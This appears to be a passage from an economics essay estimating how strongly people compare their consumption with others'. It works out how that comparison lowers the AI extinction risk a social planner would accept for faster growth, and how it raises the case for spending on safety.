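If habits were mostly external, a household's past spending would be a weak predictor of its current spending, while the economy's past spending would be a strong one. The table shows roughly this pattern. However, average spending would also change gradually if people were slow to notice economic news, and errors in household surveys push estimates of internal habits down. Aggregate data are therefore weak evidence for a large m.

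### Whose consumption counts

People seem to compare themselves mainly with others like them. *Which Ponds Do We Choose, and Why?* (Metsälampi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 6,642 mid-career Finns, some of whom could choose which of their income ranks to learn. Of those given the choice, 45.1% chose their rank within their occupation, 9.7% within their municipality and only 5.4% within the country. This fits the results of *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, where rank information had strong effects for narrow groups and weak, statistically insignificant ones for the whole nation.

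People can be curious about their rank without being envious. About a fifth of the people who could choose expected to use the information, and 12.2% said they had no interest in comparing incomes. Twice as many wanted to check that their rank was low as wanted to check that it was high. Metsälampi and colleagues conclude that most people wanted information to help them bargain over pay or find a better job.

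When everyone's income grows at the same rate, it makes no difference whether people compare themselves with their neighbors or with the whole world. If everyone becomes 10% richer, the standard of comparison rises by 10% both for a nurse who looks only at other nurses in the same town and for one who looks at everyone. The range of comparison matters when some people gain more than others. If incomes rise mostly for the owners of technology companies, and few nurses compare themselves with those owners, the nurses lose little.

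Researchers who use narrow groups can also miss part of m. Casado and colleagues allow spending to change separately in each year and season, so that they don't mistake a national boom for copying. This also removes the effect of any comparison people make with the country as a whole. The Finnish results suggest that the missing part is small, at least for income.

Comparison may also change as countries get richer. *On relative income and life satisfaction* (2025) finds that life satisfaction depends less on relative income, and more on absolute income, in rich countries than in poor ones. This is evidence against Turri's objection to the standard formula, which was that people compare more once they have met their basic needs. Comparison is also weaker where trust and individualism are higher, and stronger where inequality is higher. Countries differ in many ways besides income, so these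 results don't show what would happen to one country as it grew, but they don't support assuming that m will rise.

### Visible goods, leisure and safety

In Solnick and Hemenway's survey, far fewer people would give up vacation time than income to be ahead of others. Alpizar and colleagues found that relative position mattered for holidays and insurance, but less than for cars and houses. Insurance is the closest of these goods to safety, so the share b of the value of safety that comes from being safer than others is probably small but not zero. If m is 0.35, the shared value of safety is 1.31 times the private value when b is 0.15, and 1.54 times when b is zero.

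People compare some goods much more than others, so m for consumption as a whole depends on what they buy. In Ferrer and colleagues' data, visible goods make up almost 22% of household spending and housing another 29%. Suppose people divide an extra dollar the same way, and comparison cancels 70% of the value of the goods they compare and none of the value of the rest. Then m is about 0.15 if housing isn't among the compared goods and about 0.36 if it is, so much of the uncertainty about m comes from housing. Ferrer and colleagues doubt that people buy homes mainly to keep up with others, but a house is a standard example of a status good in the survey literature.

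### A range for m

Choice experiments, the best direct evidence, put m between about 0.3 and 0.45. The spending studies that separate the two habits fit values from about 0.3 to 0.6, if how much people copy others' spending measures how much that spending harms them. Happiness surveys are consistent with almost any value from 0 to 1, depending on the area and on how the researchers measure income. Wendner and Goulder reviewed the evidence available in 2008 and settled on 0.2 to 0.4.

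A defensible range for the strength of external habits is 0.2 to 0.5, with 0.35 as a central value. People may exaggerate their concern for rank when nothing is at stake, so the true value may be lower than the experiments' figures. The upper end allows for the possibility that people's own gains fade as they get used to them, which would make the harm to others a larger share of what is left. The value could be near zero only if the experiments were almost entirely wrong, and estimates above 0.6 rest mostly on happiness regressions that probably understate the benefit of own income. The true value has perhaps a one in four chance of lying outside the range. If it lies within the range, a planner would count between half and four-fifths of the private value of shared growth.

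## How much extinction risk would a planner accept for AI-driven growth?

If AI brought faster growth and some chance of killing everyone, an external habit would lower the value of the growth to a planner but not the value of the lives at risk. The planner would therefore usually accept less risk than private valuations would justify. How much less depends on how quickly the value of further growth falls as people get richer and on AI's other effects.

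### When to stop using AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), published as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), models the trade-off between growth and extinction risk without any comparison between people. Each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. The growth benefits everyone in every later year, and extinction would take all those years from everyone, so the number of people and the length of the future cancel out.

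What remains is a comparison between g and δ times the value of a year of life, v. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. For someone with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000, so v is 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because an extra year of life becomes more enjoyable while an extra dollar matters less. The planner keeps using AI until

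v = g/δ.

Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%, so the planner stops when v rises from today's 6 to 10. With log utility, v rises by only 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ = 2, v rises much faster, and the planner stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If δ is 2%, the stopping point is v = 5, which is below today's 6, so the planner never starts. Jones calls these values of δ "completely made up", and they are useful here only for showing how sensitive the answer is.

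No published paper seems to add an external habit to this model, so the figures below for m above zero are new calculations from Jones's formulas. They keep the private value of a year of life at 6.

When everyone's consumption grows by a fraction g, the planner counts only (1 − m) × g. The planner's rule is therefore

v / (1 − m) = g/δ.

Dividing v by 1 − m is the same correction that Frank and Sunstein's argument implies for safety at work, so nobody should apply both. With log utility, the left-hand side is 6/(1 − m) plus the logarithm of the growth in consumption. At m = 0.2, it starts at 7.5 and needs to rise by only 2.5 to reach 10. The planner uses AI for 25 years instead of 40, consumption grows 12-fold instead of 55-fold, and the total extinction risk falls from 33% to 22%.

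At m = 0.35, the central value from the evidence on external habits, the planner stops after about eight years with a total risk of 7%. At m = 0.4, the left-hand side is already 10 in the beginning, so the planner never starts. The threshold for starting doesn't depend on γ, because it concerns only the first year. Without comparison, the planner would start at any yearly risk below 1.67%. The limit falls to 1.08% with m = 0.35 and 0.83% with m = 0.5.

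### The largest one-time risk

Jones's second model avoids having to guess a yearly risk. Adopting AI raises growth from 2% a year to 10% for good, and it brings a single risk of extinction at the moment of adoption. The risk cutoff, δ*, is the largest risk at which adoption still raises expected welfare:

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI).

Welfare is easiest to follow when measured in years of today's consumption. Jones discounts the future at 2% a year, 1% for impatience and 1% because people die, so a benefit of one year's consumption every year is worth 50 in total. Each year of life at today's standard of living is worth 6 years of consumption, so life at that standard is worth 6 × 50 = 300.

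With log utility, welfare is 300 before growth is counted. Ordinary growth adds 50, for a total of 350, while AI growth adds 250, for a total of 550. The planner would therefore accept an extinction risk δ* of up to 1 − 350/550, or 36%. (Jones's table has 35% because it uses γ = 1.01.) An external habit shrinks only the two growth terms. At m = 0.2 they fall to 40 and 200, and δ* is 1 − 340/500, or 32%. At m = 0.5 they fall to 25 and 125, and δ* is 24%.

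With γ = 2, growth is worth far less to begin with. Ordinary growth adds 25 and AI growth about 42. A singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once, adds only 50, because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. In the table of cutoffs, the m = 0 column matches Jones's results except for the small difference under log utility.

| What AI brings | m = 0 | m = 0.2 | m = 0.35 | m = 0.5 |
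|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, log utility | 36% | 32% | 28% | 24% |
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, γ = 3 | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Singularity, γ = 2 | 7.1% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate, γ = 2 | 29.0% | 28.3% | 27.7% | 27.2% |

When the cutoff is small, it falls almost in proportion to 1 − m. It falls less with log utility, because much of the loss from extinction is future growth, which the planner also values less.

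With log utility, a singularity that delivers infinite consumption is worth any extinction risk short of certainty, because utility has no ceiling. This holds for any m below 1, since an infinite gain multiplied by 0.65 is still infinite. Jones finds the result unappealing and prefers values of γ above 1.

### Whose curvature?

In the table, γ is the curvature for changes that everyone shares. An economist could estimate it from how interest rates respond to growth in the whole economy. But other estimates come from individuals' choices, and under an external habit those estimates measure a different curvature.

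In the difference form with γ = 2 and α = ½, individuals' private gambles show a curvature of 4. An economist who put 4 into Jones's formulas and ignored comparison would find a cutoff of 1.0% for 10% growth. The planner's cutoff is higher, at 2.6%, because the shared curvature is 2, even though the planner counts only half the value of each extra dollar (m = ½). If the economist also applied m = ½ without changing the curvature, the cutoff would fall to 0.5%, even further from the planner's.

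In the ratio form, comparison can raise the cutoff extinction risk even when the economist estimates the individual's γ correctly. Suppose γ is 2 with or without comparison. At η = ½, the curvature for shared growth is 1.5 instead of 2. The planner counts half the value of the first extra dollar, but the value of later dollars falls more slowly. Over the whole future, the switch from 2% to 10% growth is therefore worth more than it would be without comparison, and the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 5.7%.

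The singularity cutoff rises further, from 7.1% to 9.5%. In this case, comparison slows ordinary growth's approach to the ceiling on utility without lowering the ceiling, which leaves more for AI to add. The effect doesn't continue indefinitely, and at η = 0.9 the cutoff for 10% growth is 3.8%.

The correct reading depends on whether γ is estimated from individual choices or from the behaviour of the whole economy, and the literature on AI risk mixes the two. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, defend their preferred curvature of 1.5 as typical of estimates for individuals. If people compare themselves with others as the ratio form describes, the curvature for society would be lower than that. The reduction in the table therefore holds if γ comes from the behaviour of the whole economy, but if it comes from individual choices, even the direction of the change is uncertain.

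The reference level matters less when it lags behind fast growth. With γ = 2 and α = ½, if the reference level closes a fifth of its gap with consumption each year, the cutoff for extinction risk is about 3% instead of 2.6%.

### Longer lives

Jones also lets AI halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2, this raises the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29%. The marginal utility of extra years of life doesn't fall steeply as that of extra consumption does, so longer lives can compensate for risks that higher consumption can't.

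Comparison hardly affects the benefit of longer lives, since there is no evidence that people value extra years less when their neighbours gain them too. So m applies only to the consumption part of the gain, and at m = 0.5 the cutoff is still 27.2%. Even if growth were worth nothing to the planner, longer lives alone would justify a risk of up to 25%, because they raise the value of life at today's consumption from 300 to 400.

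Giving more weight to the future widens the difference. In the singularity case, Jones lowers the discount rate so that it is only 0.55% a year without medical progress. With γ = 2, the cutoff is then 3.1% without longer lives and 91% with them. An m of 0.5 would reduce the first to 1.7% and leave the second at 91%. The second is so high because Jones assumes that births continue at the same rate, so longer lives mean more people. In a simpler example, he shows that a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk to double life expectancy if the same number of people were born each year.

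These results suggest that the case for taking large risks depends much more on medical progress than on wealth. They also rely on the assumption that people can live longer only by adopting the risky technology. If safer methods could deliver most of the medical progress, only the remainder would count in favour of taking the risk.

### The value of a year of life

The cutoffs are much more sensitive to v than to m. Growiec and Prettner's planner, with a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28% for 30% annual growth. That is far below any comparable figure from Jones's model, and it does not depend on people comparing themselves with others.

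The difference comes from how they set the value of being alive. They assume that life is worth nothing at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. With a utility curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million at Jones's figure of $40,000 for a year's consumption. Nobody's behaviour suggests a value that high. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption (v = 6) and their other assumptions are unchanged, the cutoff is 16%, and with m = 0.35 it is 11%.

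Smaller changes in v can also offset the effect of an external habit. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses consumption of $56,000 per person and the same $10 million value of life, which makes v about 4.5. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff is then 6.3% without comparison and 4.3% at m = 0.35.

Income tax matters too, because the value of life is estimated largely from pre-tax pay. With a 30% tax rate, a measured v of 6 becomes 4.2 after tax. The planner's value at m = 0.35 is then 4.2/0.65, or about 6.5, and the cutoff is 4.6%, close to Jones's original 4.9%. Internal habits require no adjustment for m.

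### When only some people gain

All these cutoffs assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, an assumption that matters more with comparison. Suppose utility is logarithmic in the ratio form with η = 0.35, and one person's consumption keeps growing at 2% a year while the average grows at 10%. If AI carried no risk, this person would be indifferent to it without comparison, but with comparison they would lose because everyone else pulls ahead. Their consumption would have to grow at 4.8% a year to leave them as well off as they would be without AI.

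A planner who counts everyone equally would accept less risk if most of the gains went to a minority, unless taxes spread them. People with different incomes would also accept different levels of risk. In Jones's model with γ = 2, someone on half the average income values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption, while someone on twice the average values it at 13 times theirs. At 10% growth, the poorer person would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, and the richer one less than 0.8%. This gap is much wider than the one between m = 0 and m = 0.5.

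### Current estimates of risk and growth

Estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similar catastrophe differ by a factor of thousands. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Growiec and Prettner list Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton's as about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's as above 95%. A group of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.38%. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given 10–25%.

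Estimates from larger groups fall between these extremes. In the survey Jones cites in his 2025 paper, the median estimate from more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In March 2026, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about 3 percentage points due to AI. That forecast may be too low, because forecasters who wrongly predicted survival would not be penalized if humanity went extinct.

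Other surveys cover lesser harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from May and June 2026 of the probability that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. These figures provide little information about extinction risk and shouldn't be compared with δ*.

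Growth forecasts also vary widely. Growiec and Prettner expect 1.75% a year without full automation and 20–30% with it, and they test rates from 5% to 40%. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth averages about 7%. The next table gives the cutoffs for three growth rates, with v = 6 and no gain in life expectancy.

| Growth with AI | γ = 2, m = 0 | γ = 2, m = 0.35 | Log utility, m = 0 | Log utility, m = 0.35 |
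|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 3.2% | 2.2% | 18% | 13% |
| 10% a year | 4.9% | 3.3% | 36% | 28% |
| 30% a year | 6.3% | 4.3% | 67% | 58% |

With γ = 2, a planner who accepts the AI researchers' higher median of 10% would refuse AI at any of these growth rates, and one who agrees with the superforecasters would adopt it at all of them, whether or not people compare. Comparison changes the decision only for planners whose risk estimates fall in between. At 5% growth, a planner who took the 3 percentage points from Metaculus as the risk would adopt AI if people didn't compare and refuse it if m were 0.35. At 10% growth, the same planner would adopt it in both cases.

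The forecasts are only roughly comparable to Jones's δ*, which is the extra risk from a single decision to adopt. They cover the rest of the century and include risks from AI that people may develop regardless of what one planner decides. If half of the forecast risk would remain without adoption, only the other half counts against adopting.

### The risk that developers impose on others

AI developers also cause an externality unrelated to habits. A company that releases a dangerous system gets the profits, while people everywhere bear the risk. Jones (2025) writes that there are "clearly huge externalities" to what the AI labs do, and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

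*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how this works when two rivals race to build artificial general intelligence. Let I be the cost of deploying it, π the chance that deployment goes well, and D the loss to each rival from a catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the planner waits until the value of deployment reaches

(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π.

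The factor of 2 appears because both rivals suffer the loss. Suppose I is 10, π is 0.9 and D is 100. The planner waits until the value is about 33, but a developer who counted only its own loss would go ahead at about 22. Competition can make matters worse, because the developers who worry most about a rival's poor safety have the strongest reason to be first.

With eight billion people instead of two rivals, the gap would be far larger than anything m could produce. The planner counts every life, so the planner's cutoffs already include this gap, and reducing δ* for it would count it twice. A developer's own decision needs both corrections, because its earnings overstate the gain to society when people compare their consumption with others', and because it ignores most of the people its system might kill. A consumption tax would correct only the overstated gain. Legal liability is a poor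 remedy for extinction risk because no one would survive to sue.

### How much to spend on safety

A planner can also pay to reduce the risk. Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a death risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person.

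Jones's baseline has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of output a year for the decade to reduce the risk, even if it cares only about people alive today. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averages 8.1% of output, though in a third of them it is zero.

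The baseline figure of 15.8% of output looks too high on its own assumptions. Spending that much for ten years costs about 1.6 years of output. This spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and since Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption, the reduction is worth at most 0.6 years. The formula seems to treat a value measured in years as if it were measured in ten-year periods.

With both measured in years, the first dollar spent on safety in Jones's baseline brings only 42 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the AI researchers' lower median, the best amount is about 8% of output a year. Jones's case for large spending therefore still holds if the risk is higher than in his baseline or if there is some concern for future generations.

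An external habit strengthens the case for spending to reduce the risk, because everyone pays together and the planner counts only 1 − m of the private cost. With m = 0.35, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 1.5% instead of 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best amount rises from about 8% of output to 13%. The habit has a smaller effect on most of the cutoffs for adopting AI.

### Whether to go slower

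A planner who values growth less doesn't necessarily want less of it. Jones's models assume the world is safe if it doesn't adopt AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops that assumption and distinguishes state risk, which comes from existing technologies such as nuclear weapons, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones.

Under state risk, total danger depends on how long the world stays at each dangerous level of technology, and faster progress shortens the stay. Richer societies also spend a larger share of what they could consume on safety. Risk can therefore rise and then fall, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve for pollution. In their illustration, the risk is now about 0.1% a year and civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year jump in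 technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world would skip ten dangerous years.

In this model, an external habit lowers the value of consumption, so the planner buys more safety but still has no reason to slow technology down. If m is 0.35, the planner should start giving up consumption for safety a little over a decade earlier than in the paper's illustration. Once safety spending is under way, the yearly risk at any given level of technology should be about 29% lower. These are approximate calculations from the paper's formulas, which hold the value of the future fixed.

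The answer is less clear for transition risk, which is probably the better description of building a superhuman AI for the first time. In Jones's simple model, speed doesn't affect the total risk. A planner with m = 0.2 stops when consumption has grown 12-fold instead of 55-fold, but has no reason to get there slowly. If doubling the speed of development quadrupled the yearly risk, the total risk would double, and going slower would be safer. If it raised the yearly risk by only 40%, the total risk would fall by about 30%.

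Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine both kinds in the revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth*. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk, so a planner would want it even if m were 0.8. Above it, faster growth raises risk, so the planner's choice depends on m again.

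Some readers take this as an argument for speed in general. In 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the business writer Web Smith argues that people escape risk by moving fast and that waiting doesn't reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a narrower claim. They stress that their argument doesn't count against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth comes from the stricter regulation that a richer society can afford. They also assume that governments choose safety policy well. If a government relied on private valuations when people compare their consumption with others', it would start too late and spend too little on safety. Faster technology would then reduce the risk by less than their model predicts, or even increase it.
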